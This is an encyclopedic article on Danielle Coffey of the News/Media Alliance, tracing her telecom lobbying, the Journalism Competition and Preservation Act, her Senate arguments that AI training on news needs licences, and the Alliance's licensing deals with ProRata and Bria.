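# Danielle Coffey: her career and the rise of AI licensing at the News/Media Alliance

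## Legal training, telecommunications and the path to chief executive, to June 2023

Danielle Coffey is an American communications lawyer and lobbyist. Since 1 June 2023 she has been president and chief executive of the News/Media Alliance (the Alliance), the main trade association of news and magazine publishers in the United States. She represents publishers before Congress and regulators, and in dealings with technology companies. A growing part of her work concerns whether AI companies should pay for the publishers' articles they copy.

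The News/Media Alliance, based in Arlington, Virginia, lobbies, researches its members' business and gives them practical help. When it announced Coffey's appointment, it put its membership at approximately 2,000 news and magazine companies in the United States and Canada. It had already claimed more than 2,000 news organisations in 2018, four years before it merged with the magazine publishers' association, so the merger did not visibly raise the count. The Alliance is small next to the companies it argues with. Together with its affiliate, the American Press Institute, it reported revenue of $13 million in 2021, according to CEO Update's *David Chavern to lead Consumer Brands Association*.

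### Copyright and the ways AI companies use articles

Copyright gives the owner of an article the right to decide who may copy it. A licence is the owner's permission, usually in return for money, and AI licensing means that a publisher permits an AI company to use its content. Some copying needs no permission. Under the American rule of fair use, a judge weighs four factors in each case: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. The last factor gives publishers a reason to care about licences beyond the fees. If AI companies already pay for articles, a publisher can argue that unpaid copying costs it real income.

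AI companies mostly use articles in two ways. In training, a developer builds a model by adjusting it on enormous collections of text. The articles affect the model as a whole, and it is hard to trace an answer to a particular newspaper. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when someone asks a question and writes its answer from them. A person who asks a chatbot about last night's council vote may get a paragraph based on one reporter's story and may never visit the newspaper's site. Both uses require copies, which companies often get with crawlers, software that automatically visits websites and copies their pages. Search engines have used crawlers for decades, so publishers were arguing about them long before chatbots arrived.

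### Telecommunications, to 2015

Coffey is from California and earned her first degree at San Diego State University. She then earned a law degree at Catholic University, specialising in communications law. The Alliance's published biographies do not give dates for either degree.

Coffey spent the first part of her career in telecommunications. By February 2008 she was vice president of government affairs at the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), which represents companies that make and supply network equipment. In a statement in TMC's *TIA* (2008), she argued against new rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or favour particular traffic. She said the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) already had the authority to deal with complaints. TIA's quarterly disclosure that summer, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2008), lists her as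 one of two lobbyists on net neutrality, two bills to map broadband coverage and a bill about access to communications and video. In June 2009 she spoke for TIA on the national broadband plan. RF Globalnet's *TIA Outlines Key Principles And Recommendations For National Broadband Plan* (2009) shows that TIA wanted more spectrum, more federal funding and tax credits for investment.

Her name is also on comments about competition in mobile phones that the Telecommunications Industry Association (2011) filed with the FCC. TIA, which then had 500 member companies, defended exclusive deals between handset makers and carriers and asked the commission to "allow the market, instead of government, to choose winners and losers". Ten years later Coffey was asking Congress to make Google and Facebook negotiate with newspapers. Lobbyists argue for the people who employ them, so it would be unfair to read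 much into the contrast. But the later campaign did not follow naturally from the earlier one, and what carried over was knowledge of how Congress and the FCC work.

Documents from the time do not support the statement by Maher (2023), in *News Media Alliance promotes Danielle Coffey to CEO and president*, a report for the trade publication Press Gazette, that Coffey was TIA's "vice president and general counsel for more than a decade". In 2008 and 2009 TIA called her only vice president for government affairs. The earliest known document to add "general counsel" is the 2011 filing, dated 5 December. The title appears again in the Telecommunications Industry Association's *TIA 2014 Innovation Agenda* (2014).

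The dated evidence shows that Coffey was general counsel for a little over three years. She may have held the post for longer, because a missing title does not prove that she lacked it. A filing by the Telecommunications Industry Association (2012) omits "general counsel" five months after she had signed using that title. The Alliance claims only that she worked "in the telecom industry for over 10 years", so the claim that she was general counsel for ten years most likely combines her time in the industry with her last title.

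Coffey left the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) in the spring of 2015. That May, TIA hired two people for the roles her title had covered, a senior vice president for government affairs and a new general counsel (*TIA Announces Three New Top Executives*, 2015).

### The newspaper association, 2015 to 2022

Coffey joined the Newspaper Association of America, as the Alliance was then called, in April 2015. Its president, Caroline Little, a lawyer and former digital publisher, had just announced that she would leave at the end of August, Poynter (2015) reported. David Chavern, who went on to lead the association for seven years and promote Coffey twice, came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and started on 14 October. The association's chair told Poynter at the time that its members ranged from the New York Times to small-town weeklies. These differences later caused trouble.

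Her first title there is uncertain because the Alliance's later releases omit it and lobbying disclosures list names without positions. Her work is better documented, and it included copyright from early on. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2016), which covers the association's activity early that year, lists her under the congressional review of copyright law, patent reform, tax, freedom of information and a bill to protect free speech. She was also the only lobbyist it listed on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts telemarketing.

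In September 2016 the association renamed itself the News Media Alliance and stopped requiring members to print a paper. Poynter (2016) reported that the first two digital-only members were the Independent Journal Review and Spirited Media. Chavern's complaint about the platforms was mild at that point. He said his members had no trouble with Google as a way for readers to find them, and that the question with Facebook was how to split the revenue.

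By 2018 Coffey's work centred on the technology platforms. On 10 September the News Media Alliance (2018) promoted her to senior vice president, strategic initiatives and counsel. The new role included seeking partnerships with technology companies and pressing for better terms "through legislative and legal solutions", and she kept responsibility for copyright. The Alliance later promoted her to executive vice president and general counsel. Its release about this second promotion is undated, but it must have come after September 2018 and probably before the magazine merger of July 2022, since it uses the association's pre-merger name.

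According to her official biography, the News/Media Alliance's *Danielle Coffey*, she served "since 2015 as Executive Vice President and General Counsel". That cannot be right if the Alliance promoted her to senior vice president in 2018 and to executive vice president afterwards. The releases are better evidence because the Alliance issued them as the promotions happened. The biography applies the last title she held before becoming chief executive to all eight years and leaves out at least two promotions.

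### The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act

Coffey's main cause as general counsel was a bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA). Google can do without any single newspaper, so a newspaper that demands payment alone has little leverage. A thousand newspapers bargaining together would have more, but newspapers are competitors, and competitors who agree on a price, or agree to withhold their product until they get it, risk breaking the antitrust laws. *Saving the News from Big Tech*, a brief for the bill from the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, explains that the bill offered publishers a temporary exemption from those laws, which covered only the collective bargaining itself.

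The version that senators introduced in March 2021 did one thing. For four years, publishers could negotiate jointly with the largest online distributors, or jointly withhold content from them, without antitrust liability. It did not oblige the platforms to reply. In August 2022 the sponsors, led by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Kennedy, released a much stronger draft. It doubled the exemption to eight years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Local News Would Get Help Against Big Tech in Revamped Bill*, and it required the platforms to bargain. (The American Economic Liberties Project gives six years, so the term may have changed again between drafts.)

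The U.S. Senate's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act* (2022), as it reached the full chamber, covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States. The platform also needed either a billion users worldwide or an owner with annual US sales or a market value above $550 billion. Two or more publishers could form a "joint negotiation entity", in which each member had one vote. They could not turn other publishers away because of their size or views.

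Maher (2022), in *The updated Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA) bill, explained*, set out the timetable. After the publishers gave notice, the platform would have 30 days to acknowledge it, and the publishers could immediately start restricting its access to their content. The two sides would then have 180 days to reach a deal. If they failed, the publishers could call for final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one offer and a panel of three must choose between them within 60 days. If the publishers asked for $100 million and the platform offered $10 million, the panel could not award $55 million, so a side that made an extreme offer would probably lose to a more moderate one. The platform would begin paying within 90 days of the decision, and the money would reach publishers within another 60. The whole process would take at most 420 days from first notice to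 payment.

Broadcasters could bargain jointly but not demand arbitration, according to MLex's *US lawmakers update bipartisan news publishing competition bill featuring arbitration, sunset clauses* (2022). Publishers would share 65% of any award in proportion to what they spent on employing journalists.

"Once we move forward, we'll be able to compel payment from the platforms," Coffey told WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. This slightly overstated the bill's power. The bill required negotiation and then arbitration, and as Maher pointed out, an arbitration panel could pick a platform's offer to pay nothing.

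The bill defined "access" to content as "acquiring, crawling, or indexing" it, which also describes how AI developers collect articles. But the bill applied only to the very largest platforms that display news or direct users to it, so it would not have covered a young company that copied articles only to train a model.

The August draft also excluded publications with more than 1,500 full-time employees, including the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. It is odd for a trade association to back a bill that leaves out such large publishers, and Maher asked Coffey about it. She said there had been "a lot of concern that this was going to be a windfall" for large national publishers, and that the lead sponsors thought the limit better suited the bill's purpose. The Republican senator Mike Lee had complained of such a windfall for the Times and the Post. Coffey denied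 that the limit was meant to placate Republicans, but acknowledged that it would make the bill "more tolerable" to them.

Hal Singer, an economist who had argued for the JCPA before the Senate, objected to the bill's exclusion of the Times and two other publications. He told Maher that even the Times is tiny next to Google, and that a players' union does not expel LeBron James because he needs it least. His economic argument seems right, since publishers would have less bargaining power without the three publications a platform would least like to lose.

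Opponents also criticised the limit. The technology blog Techdirt said it would encourage owners to buy large newspapers and cut them to below 1,500 staff. The Alliance replied that apart from the three excluded titles no American newspaper came close to that number, and that payments depended on how many journalists a publisher had. This was a good answer about newspapers, but it did not address a complaint about broadcasters that opponents made in a joint letter of December 2022, published by the R Street Institute (2022). They wrote that the limit did not apply to broadcasters, so the bill favoured groups such as Sinclair and iHeart over the local papers it was supposed to save. The bill's text supports them on the limit, which appears in the definition of a qualifying publication but not in that of a broadcaster. The text also excluded television networks but included the stations they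 own.

From the left, the media advocacy group Free Press (2022) objected that the bill would let news companies "form cartels" and would do little for places with no local news. The cartel charge is accurate, since an antitrust exemption permits what antitrust law forbids. Whether it is a good objection depends on whether one thinks the platforms' power justifies giving news companies matching power. In *Is the JCPA Coming Back?*, the technology policy group Public Knowledge also opposed the exemption.

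The point about places without news is harder to answer, because a formula based on spending on journalists sends nothing to a county that has none. Some liberal legislators also worried that the money might go to chains that had laid off reporters while paying executives and owners handsomely, according to the Local News Initiative's *Pro-Journalism Legislation Faces a Make-or-Break Session* (2022). The formula helps somewhat here, because a chain that cuts its newsroom also cuts its share. In the same article, Coffey stressed the urgency, saying, "Our industry is in peril."

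She thought the bill's support in both parties gave it "a fighting chance". ProPublica's *S.673* lists seven Democrats and eight Republicans among the cosponsors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 15 votes to 7, according to Radio Online's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act Introduced*, and sent it to the full Senate on 28 November 2022. With the session nearly over, supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, but Congress removed it after opposition from Google and Meta, according to Engadget's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act*. The Columbia Journalism Review declared the bill dead. It added that a fair number of the groups opposing it had received funding from Google or Meta, or had close commercial ties with them, within the previous five years, though this does not make the point about broadcasters less true.

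Klobuchar and Kennedy tried again in March 2023, as Felton reported for the Pennsylvania news outlet Trib Live. The committee approved the new bill too, by 14 votes to 7, according to a release on the News/Media Alliance's *Danielle Coffey* page, but the bill never became law.

### The succession

Chavern left just as the first bill failed. The Consumer Brands Association's *Consumer Brands Announces David Chavern as Next CEO* gives 3 January 2023 as his first day at that association, which represents makers of packaged goods. MediaPost reported that Robert Walden, the Alliance's chief financial officer, served as interim chief executive while a committee under Debi Chirichella, the president of Hearst Magazines, looked for a successor with the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds. The committee chose Coffey, who had run the Alliance's lobbying. She took over on 1 June 2023, about five months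 after Chavern started his new job.

She inherited a broader association than the one she had joined. Its merger with MPA – the Association of Magazine Publishers the previous July had added magazines to newspapers and digital publications, and in the announcement Coffey called the expanded membership a "tremendous opportunity." Outside the Alliance, people knew her for the JCPA. *News/Media Alliance announces new president & CEO, Danielle Coffey* (2023), published by the National Newspaper Association, a separate trade group, quotes its chair, John Galer, praising her "skillful industry-organizing" for the bill.

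The board wanted Coffey to continue the Alliance's existing work. Maribel Perez Wadsworth, its chair, said that Coffey would bring momentum to the Alliance's priorities, "including a laser focus on passage" of the JCPA. No other bill appears in the announcement, and neither does AI, although the Alliance had published a set of AI Principles that April. Copyright appears near the end, after postal rates and the First Amendment, in a list of policy issues on which the Alliance helps its members.

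## The case for paid licences, put to Congress in 2023 and 2024

The Alliance had been raising concerns about AI for months before Coffey became chief executive. In February 2023 the News/Media Alliance (2023) complained to the federal government's National AI Advisory Committee that technology companies were using its members' reporting for machine learning without a licence. It thought copyright law already prohibited this and that publishers' problem was enforcing the law.

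The AI Principles followed in April 2023, about six weeks before Coffey took over. The Alliance's release about them is undated, but a later filing by the News/Media Alliance (2023) cites a copy with 20 April 2023 in its file name. The News/Media Alliance quoted Coffey, then executive vice president and general counsel, calling payment "a simple exchange of value", and presented the JCPA as a way to get it.

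The News/Media Alliance's *AI Principles* name three uses of articles for which AI companies must negotiate: training, surfacing and synthesizing. Surfacing means showing a publisher's text in reply to a user, perhaps with a short introduction that the system writes. Synthesizing means summarising, explaining or analysing that text. For example, a chatbot asked about a library closure would be surfacing if it displayed four paragraphs from the local paper, and synthesizing if it drew on three papers' reports to write four paragraphs of its own.

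Copyright supports some of these demands better than others because it protects a reporter's wording but not the facts reported. A newspaper therefore has a better claim against a system that displays its paragraphs than against one that restates its facts in new words. The Alliance also relied on contract, noting that most publishers' terms of service did not authorise any of the three uses. It rejected any requirement that publishers opt out, and insisted that letting a search engine index a site does not amount to agreeing to AI use, a point Coffey later emphasised much more.

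On 6 September, with Coffey now chief executive, the Alliance and 25 other organisations issued Global Principles for AI. The signatories included newspaper associations from Brazil, Denmark and Japan, as well as academic publishers. The principles call for respect for intellectual property, efficient licensing, attribution and disclosure of training data, and for vaguer aims such as alignment with human values (News/Media Alliance, 2023). They did not bind any AI company, but they let Coffey present payment as a demand shared by publishers around the world, not just one American lobby.

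### The white paper and its ratio

The Alliance had mostly asserted that AI companies valued its members' work until 30 October, when it published evidence in a white paper, *How the pervasive copying of expressive works* (2023). The paper combines a legal argument by the Alliance's counsel and two outside lawyers with a technical appendix by Vince Conitzer, Aakar Gupta, Eric Sodomka and their team, whose research the Alliance commissioned.

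The researchers counted the distinct web addresses from 16 publications, whose domains members had volunteered, in four public collections. The baseline was Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of the web. The other three were assembled for training language models. Google filtered C4 from an earlier crawl. People outside OpenAI built OpenWebText and OpenWebText2 from links that Reddit users had voted up, to imitate collections that OpenAI had not released.

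| Collection | Who built it | Share of addresses from the 16 publications | Ratio to Common Crawl, from the rounded shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (one crawl, July/August 2021) | Common Crawl | 0.02% | 1 |
| C4 | Google | 0.15% | about 7.5 |
| OpenWebText | Independent researchers | 1.8% | about 90 |
| OpenWebText2 | EleutherAI, a non-profit | 1.97% | about 98 |

The Alliance summarised this as overweighting "by a factor ranging from over 5 to almost 100". As a hypothetical example, suppose a crawl of 100,000 pages includes 20 from a local newspaper, or 0.02%. A developer removes spam, duplicates and shopping pages and keeps 1,000 pages, 10 of them from the newspaper. The newspaper's share is now 1%, so the new collection overweights it by a factor of 50, even though the developer has dropped half of the newspaper's pages and 99% of the collection comes from elsewhere.

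Fortune (2023) misreported the researchers' finding when it wrote that publishers' content was used "five to 100 times more frequently than open web data".

The ratio is decent evidence of value, because people who want good text for training keep these publications at a much higher rate than the average web page. Coffey drew that conclusion in a News/Media Alliance release, saying that developers "recognize our unique value". But C4, the only collection in the study built by a commercial AI developer, has the lowest factor, and the factors near 100 reflect the votes of Reddit users. One publication supplied 67% of the sample's addresses in OpenWebText and 62% in OpenWebText2, while two of the sixteen had a smaller share of both than of Common Crawl. This suggests that the extra value belongs mainly to a few publications, which is awkward for an association that represents small weeklies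 as well as national titles.

The ratio does little to settle whether developers infringed copyright. A company that unlawfully copies one article infringes whether or not news is overrepresented, and if training is fair use, a factor of 100 does not make it unlawful. The Alliance's lawyers used the ratio more narrowly, as a sign that developers want journalists' writing for its expression, which bears on the purpose of the copying. The researchers cautioned that their counts do not show how many works from any publisher went into a commercial model.

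They also looked for signs that models had retained articles. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced 231 consecutive words of a Boston Globe investigation when given part of its opening sentence and told to continue it. It did nearly the same with a New York Times article. These results prove that GPT-4 could reproduce articles, but they don't measure how often it did so for ordinary users, because the researchers wrote the prompts to extract as much text as possible and reported three examples from about 25 texts they had considered.

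Another test was less convincing. The researchers removed a name from each of 628 sentences published in 2021 and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. It succeeded 25.8% of the time when they named the newspaper and 17.8% when they gave no hint, which they took as evidence of training on the articles. But naming the newspaper also raised the success rate for sentences from 2023, after GPT-4's stated training cutoff, from 17.2% to 22.3%. Some of the gain therefore probably came from something other than memorised articles, such as information about whom a given paper tends to write about. However, the researchers acknowledged that GPT-4 had information about some events after that cutoff, so the 2023 articles were an imperfect control.

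### Coffey's argument in the Senate

Coffey made the case for paid licences to senators twice in six weeks. On 29 November 2023 she took part in an AI Insight Forum, one of a series of Senate discussions led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. On 10 January 2024 she testified before the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, two weeks after the New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement.

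In her *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2023) to the forum, Coffey argued that a language model works by analysing sequences of words, so it needs the wording, which copyright protects. She was replying to developers' claim that a model learns facts, which nobody owns. Borrowing a phrase from an article co-written by the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, she said that such systems copy "expression for expression's sake". The choice was shrewd because the white paper counts Lemley among the technology's proponents.

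She went further and said that models memorise "without ever absorbing any underlying concepts". This is the weakest part of the argument, and she did not need it, because the developer has copied the articles to build the model even if the model understands them. The white paper also makes this point, noting that even libraries must acquire their books lawfully.

American courts had allowed search engines to copy whole works because the copies helped people find the originals. Coffey argued that chatbots' answers compete with the originals instead. She thought retrieval-augmented generation made this worse because it extended the competition from archives to that morning's news.

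This distinction is strong in law, but in early 2024 Coffey had little evidence of how much traffic chatbots would take. In written answers after the hearing, published as *Questions for the Record*, she cited a study finding that 64.82% of Google searches in 2020 ended without a click to another site. The study predates ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much more traffic chatbots would take.

Coffey also argued that publishers were losing fees they could have earned from AI companies. In the January *Statement of Danielle Coffey* (2024), she accused developers of "usurping licensing markets", which bears on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. TIME's *Experts Warn Congress of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024) noted that OpenAI had by then made agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer. A sceptic can object that the reasoning is circular,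 because a publisher loses a fee only if the law entitled it to one, which is the point in dispute. The white paper answers with an earlier case against the oil company Texaco, in which a court counted lost fees for photocopied articles because a workable market for such licences already existed. On that reasoning, OpenAI's two deals also strengthened the case of publishers who had no part in them.

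Her last point, about Google, concerned antitrust law more than copyright. In January she told senators that more than 70% of publishers' referral audience came from two platforms. If a dominant search engine also writes AI answers from the pages it indexes, a publisher must accept both uses or lose its readers. Coffey called this a Hobson's choice, or in antitrust terms a tying arrangement, in which a company that controls one product makes customers take another with it.

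Roger Lynch, the chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, said more bluntly at the same hearing that publishers who refused AI output had to leave search altogether. Tobitt (2024), in *While New York Times litigates over AI, many media companies will liquidate*, pointed out that Google and Bing had both told publishers how to opt out without disappearing from search results. This objection is weaker against Coffey's version if hers concerns AI answers within search, because permission to train a model is separate from permission to summarise today's article on a results page. Even so, her version was partly a forecast, since she said in her written answers that Google "may try" to feed its AI systems with fresh news it had collected for search.

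### Her requests to Congress

The two statements make nearly the same requests, often in the same words. The main ones were these:

- Congress should make developers keep and disclose records of the copyrighted material they train on without permission, including how heavily they weight it.
- It should make explicit that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text that an AI system generates.
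- It should encourage voluntary licences, including collective ones where the law already permits them, and not turn to regulation of the licensing market as a first resort.
- It should stop companies from making search ranking, advertising or other services depend on whether a publisher allows AI training.

The request for records matters most in practice, because a publisher that does not know what a developer copied cannot sue over it or set a price for it. In November Coffey wanted guidelines on when AI companies should explain their outputs, but by January she wanted Congress to require explanations and links to the sources.

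The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had already introduced a bill to do what Coffey asked on Section 230.

Coffey asked for voluntary licensing while campaigning for the JCPA, which would have sent platforms to arbitration. The white paper reconciles the two positions by arguing that publishers could bargain freely with most AI developers, but not with those whose control over publishers' traffic gave them market power. This is consistent, although the exception included Google, one of the most important AI developers.

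### Whether Congress should settle fair use

Lynch asked the senators only for a declaration that training on publishers' content and reproducing it in answers was not fair use. If Congress made that declaration, he said, "the free market will take care of the rest". MediaPost's *Conde Nast CEO Lynch Urges Congress To Act On GenAI* reports that he asked in written testimony for a clarification that both uses "must be licensed and compensated".

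Coffey agreed with him about what the law should require but thought existing law largely required it already. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked whether new legislation was necessary, Coffey replied that there was room for Congress to act but that current laws provided adequate protection, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), which paraphrases the witnesses. Curtis LeGeyt of the National Association of Broadcasters was more reluctant and called talk of legislation "premature".

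In her written testimony, Coffey came a little closer to Lynch's position. She wrote that policymakers must recognise unlicensed commercial training as infringing when the resulting system competes with the articles, and should push the industry to admit it. But she asked them to recognise existing law, while Lynch asked for a new statement of it. Her choice made good tactical sense, though she did not give this reason. The New York Times, an Alliance member, was arguing in court that OpenAI had already broken the law, and OpenAI's lawyers could have quoted any publishers who told Congress that the law needed fixing.

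Lynch replied that he expected many media companies to go out of business before the lawsuits and appeals had finished. This should have worried Coffey more than him, since she had just told the senators that more than two newspapers were closing every week, and a small weekly can't fund years of litigation. He was right that the courts would be slow. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, was still describing the courts' fair use rulings as unpredictable and divergent that year.

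Public Knowledge, which had also opposed the JCPA, urged the subcommittee not to pursue any news-specific copyright legislation. In *Oversight of AI* (2024), its letter for the hearing, the group predicted that courts would probably find training to be fair use and said that existing law could deal with any answers that infringed copyright. Like Coffey, it was content with existing law, but it expected that law to favour the developers.

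### Jeff Jarvis's case for broad fair use

Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor at the City University of New York, was the only witness who argued against the publishers. Jarvis (2024), in *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, said that journalists constantly read one another's work, learn from it and reuse the facts. He saw the question as whether AI should have the same right. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether he wanted fair use to be broader or narrower, he chose broader.

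He supported this with history. The first American copyright act, in 1790, covered maps, charts and books, and the statute did not include newspapers until 1909. In the meantime, Congress let newspapers send one another free copies by post, and "scissors editors" cut out articles and reprinted them. When radio arrived, publishers accused broadcasters, too, of stealing their content and warned that democracy was in danger.

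The history is a fair answer to the New York Times's complaint, which traced strong protection for news back to the nation's founding. It is weaker support for AI companies in 2024, because newspapers had by then been protected by statute for over a century. The scissors editors also exchanged material with one another, which is closer to licensing than to scraping.

Coffey responded to the idea of a right to learn by arguing that models do not learn as people do, because they keep the text. In her written follow-up, she rejected OpenAI's description of verbatim copying as a "rare bug", citing a hundred examples attached to the New York Times complaint and a study in which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities extracted training text from language models. This is good evidence that models store some of their training text. Jarvis could still reply that a court could penalise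 the copied passages and allow the training, which was roughly Public Knowledge's position.

She also told the Insight Forum that publishers did not oppose fair use, since they rely on it whenever they quote a document or a rival to comment on it. She objected to a version so wide that it "would swallow copyright in its entirety".

Jarvis also argued that if news organisations put all their work behind paywalls or demanded that archives such as Common Crawl delete it, only propaganda and spam would remain for citizens and machines to read for free. Coffey feared a similar result from unpaid copying, which she thought would bankrupt the publications that produce reliable news and leave the models with nothing good to train on. Neither had evidence of which danger was greater. Jarvis thought publishers could simply tell crawlers to stay away, but Coffey called such opt-outs "blunt and flawed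 instruments".

Jarvis offered Canada as a warning. After Canada required large platforms to pay for news, Meta removed news links from Facebook there. Jarvis said that Facebook lost no traffic while publishers lost up to a third of theirs. In her written answers, Coffey called Meta's move irresponsible because it coincided with dangerous wildfires and some Canadians relied on Facebook for updates. If Jarvis's figures are right, publishers needed Facebook's links more than Facebook needed their news. But a chatbot's answer, unlike a link, may keep readers away from a newspaper, so the Canadian case is a poor guide to what publishers would lose if AI companies stopped using their work.

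Jarvis and Coffey both preferred to avoid compulsory licensing. Jarvis had objected when the Copyright Office raised the idea, and Coffey asked only for voluntary deals. Jarvis also warned that publishers would extend copyright to AI in ways that hurt new and small competitors. Coffey had no good answer to this. She wrote at length about the danger that AI would entrench Google and Meta, but if every developer must pay for news, Google can afford it far more easily than a start-up can.

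## Licences for members and the dispute with Google, 2024 to spring 2026

In January 2024 Coffey asked senators to encourage voluntary licences, including collective ones. By the spring of 2025 the Alliance was offering its members one with ProRata, a start-up that Bill Gross founded in 2024 to build AI products and pay for the articles they use. The Alliance's announcement is undated, but its web page offering the licence existed by 26 April 2025, so the agreement was made no later than that. A second licence, with a company called Bria, followed in March 2026.

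### The ProRata and Bria licences

Only Alliance members may join the ProRata licence, under which they supply text for the company's answer engine, which began as a search site called Gist.ai. The engine uses retrieval-augmented generation and estimates how much each publisher's work contributed to an answer. According to the News/Media Alliance, ProRata promised publishers half of all revenue from Gist.ai, which they divide based on those estimates. An executive at the publisher Mansueto Ventures told Digiday that ProRata does not use the articles to train a large language model. This matters to publishers because they can stop a system from fetching future articles but can't easily remove old ones from a trained model.

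ProRata has since changed its main product to a search box, with advertising, that publishers embed in their own pages, according to the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at Oxford University. If a reader of a sports site asked the box about a stadium tax, a newspaper that covered the tax would earn part of the advertising revenue even though the reader never visited its site. ProRata told the institute that it had over 200 partners with almost 1,500 publications, and that more than 150 of these carried the box. Those totals include publishers that joined without the Alliance's help, such as The Atlantic and McClatchy, which were partners before the Alliance made its offer.

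Bria launched image-generating models in 2023, using licensed images from companies such as Getty Images, and had never licensed news before its agreement with the News/Media Alliance. Its customers are businesses that want reliable material for their own AI tools. In Digiday's *News/Media Alliance signs AI licensing deal to unlock recurring RAG revenue*, Bria's chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, gave the example of a financial assistant that cites licensed articles when it summarises market conditions. Publishers choose which content to license and remain free to license it elsewhere. They split the revenue equally with Bria, which measures use with its own attribution model. The product was still in development when the Alliance announced the agreement.

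### A bridge without joint bargaining

The Alliance, which Coffey described to Digiday as "the bridge", negotiates template terms with the AI company, and each member that likes them signs its own contract with that company. A member interested in ProRata asks for a summary of the key terms, can request the full agreement, and then signs an authorisation form, but it cannot change the terms. The Alliance calls the licences collective only in the sense that it offers them to every member, and members may make their own deals instead.

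The licensing arrangement does not include the joint bargaining or arbitration that the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA) would have allowed. If an AI company offered publishers 20% of revenue, the Alliance could decline to pass the offer on to its members, but organising them to refuse it would create an antitrust risk.

The template saves time and lawyers' fees. A weekly paper without a lawyer gets a contract that someone has already negotiated, and an AI company can reach about 2,200 publishers without meeting each one separately. Coffey said she found collective deals attractive for their "sheer practicality". But the template gives a company that is reluctant to pay no new reason to do so. ProRata and Bria already want to pay because they sell licensed content.

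### What a member might earn

If a product earned $100,000 in a year, half of that, $50,000, would go to publishers, and a publisher credited with 0.2% of the use would receive $100. If the product earned $10 million, with the same share of use, that publisher would receive $10,000.

A publisher's income depends on attribution as much as on revenue. An answer about a flood might draw on a local paper's report of a broken levee and a national paper's long article about flood insurance. A method that counts words would credit the national paper with most of the answer. A method that credits the article containing the fact the reader wanted might favour the local paper. If a change of method cut the publisher's share in the example from 0.2% to 0.1%, its income would fall to $50.

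ProRata and Bria each run their own attribution system, so the company that pays publishers also measures what they are owed. The fixed 50% share reduces the risk, because a company that owes publishers $50,000 in total saves nothing by crediting one of them less and another more. It could still favour publishers it wants to keep, and a small paper would have trouble detecting that.

Revenue is the bigger problem. Gist.ai had about 36,000 visits in April 2025, according to Similarweb data published by Digiday. At that rate, it would need to earn about 23 cents per visit to make $100,000 a year. The search box may do better because it appears on sites that already have readers. However, Rob Kelly, who hosts a show about media and AI and has logged 99 licensing deals, said that as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal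 about the future of publishing*, 2026). There are no public figures to check this against. The Alliance has not disclosed how many members have signed either licence or how much any of them has received.

Outsiders can't judge the terms because the agreements are confidential. Coffey told Digiday only that Bria's were "very fair". Bria and the Alliance declined to name Bria's clients, saying that many of the clients' products are unfinished and that the clients prefer not to reveal their sources. Such secrecy is common in business, but it means nobody outside the programme can check whether there is much demand for members' articles.

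The licences might help publishers in fair use cases, even if the payments are tiny, because they are further evidence of a licensing market. The News/Media Alliance said the Bria agreement "further bolsters a steadily-growing market". But an AI company's lawyers could cite $100 cheques as evidence that the articles are worth little.

### Larger deals and who sets the price

The biggest AI companies are not parties to either licence. They deal directly with large publishers, for far more than the hypothetical $100. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is worth $250 million, or about $50 million a year, according to The Media Copilot. The New York Times has a licence with Amazon that covers summaries, short excerpts and training. Tobitt (2026) reported in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that OpenAI has signed around 20 deals with publishers. Madhav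 Chinnappa, a consultant who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. That leaves out almost all of the Alliance's members, and they may have missed their chance, because the large agreements seemed to be slowing down, according to Pachal (2026) in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*.

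Publishers elsewhere have tried other ways to work together. In February 2026, the Guardian, the BBC, the Financial Times, the Telegraph and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), which is writing technical standards and a licensing framework. Tobitt reported that by October it had added more than 40 members, including the New York Times. SPUR has much more famous members than the Alliance's licensing programme is known to have, but it has no buyer because it does not license anything itself. Its members make their own deals.

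Denmark has gone furthest, with almost its entire news industry negotiating through one organisation, much as the JCPA would have allowed. The Reuters Institute found that the Danish publishers had won interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets in search results, though they still disagreed with Google about the price. They had no deal with OpenAI, and in February 2026 they announced a lawsuit against it. The organisation's chief executive, Karen Rønde, said that many technology companies declined to take part in voluntary mediation or arbitration. The Danish experience suggests that the JCPA's compulsory arbitration was at least as important as its permission to bargain together.

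In practice, buyers mostly set the price. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) cites an estimate that data brokers, which scrape websites and resell the content, have a market of about $1 billion. So businesses will pay for fresh web content, but most of the money does not go to publishers.

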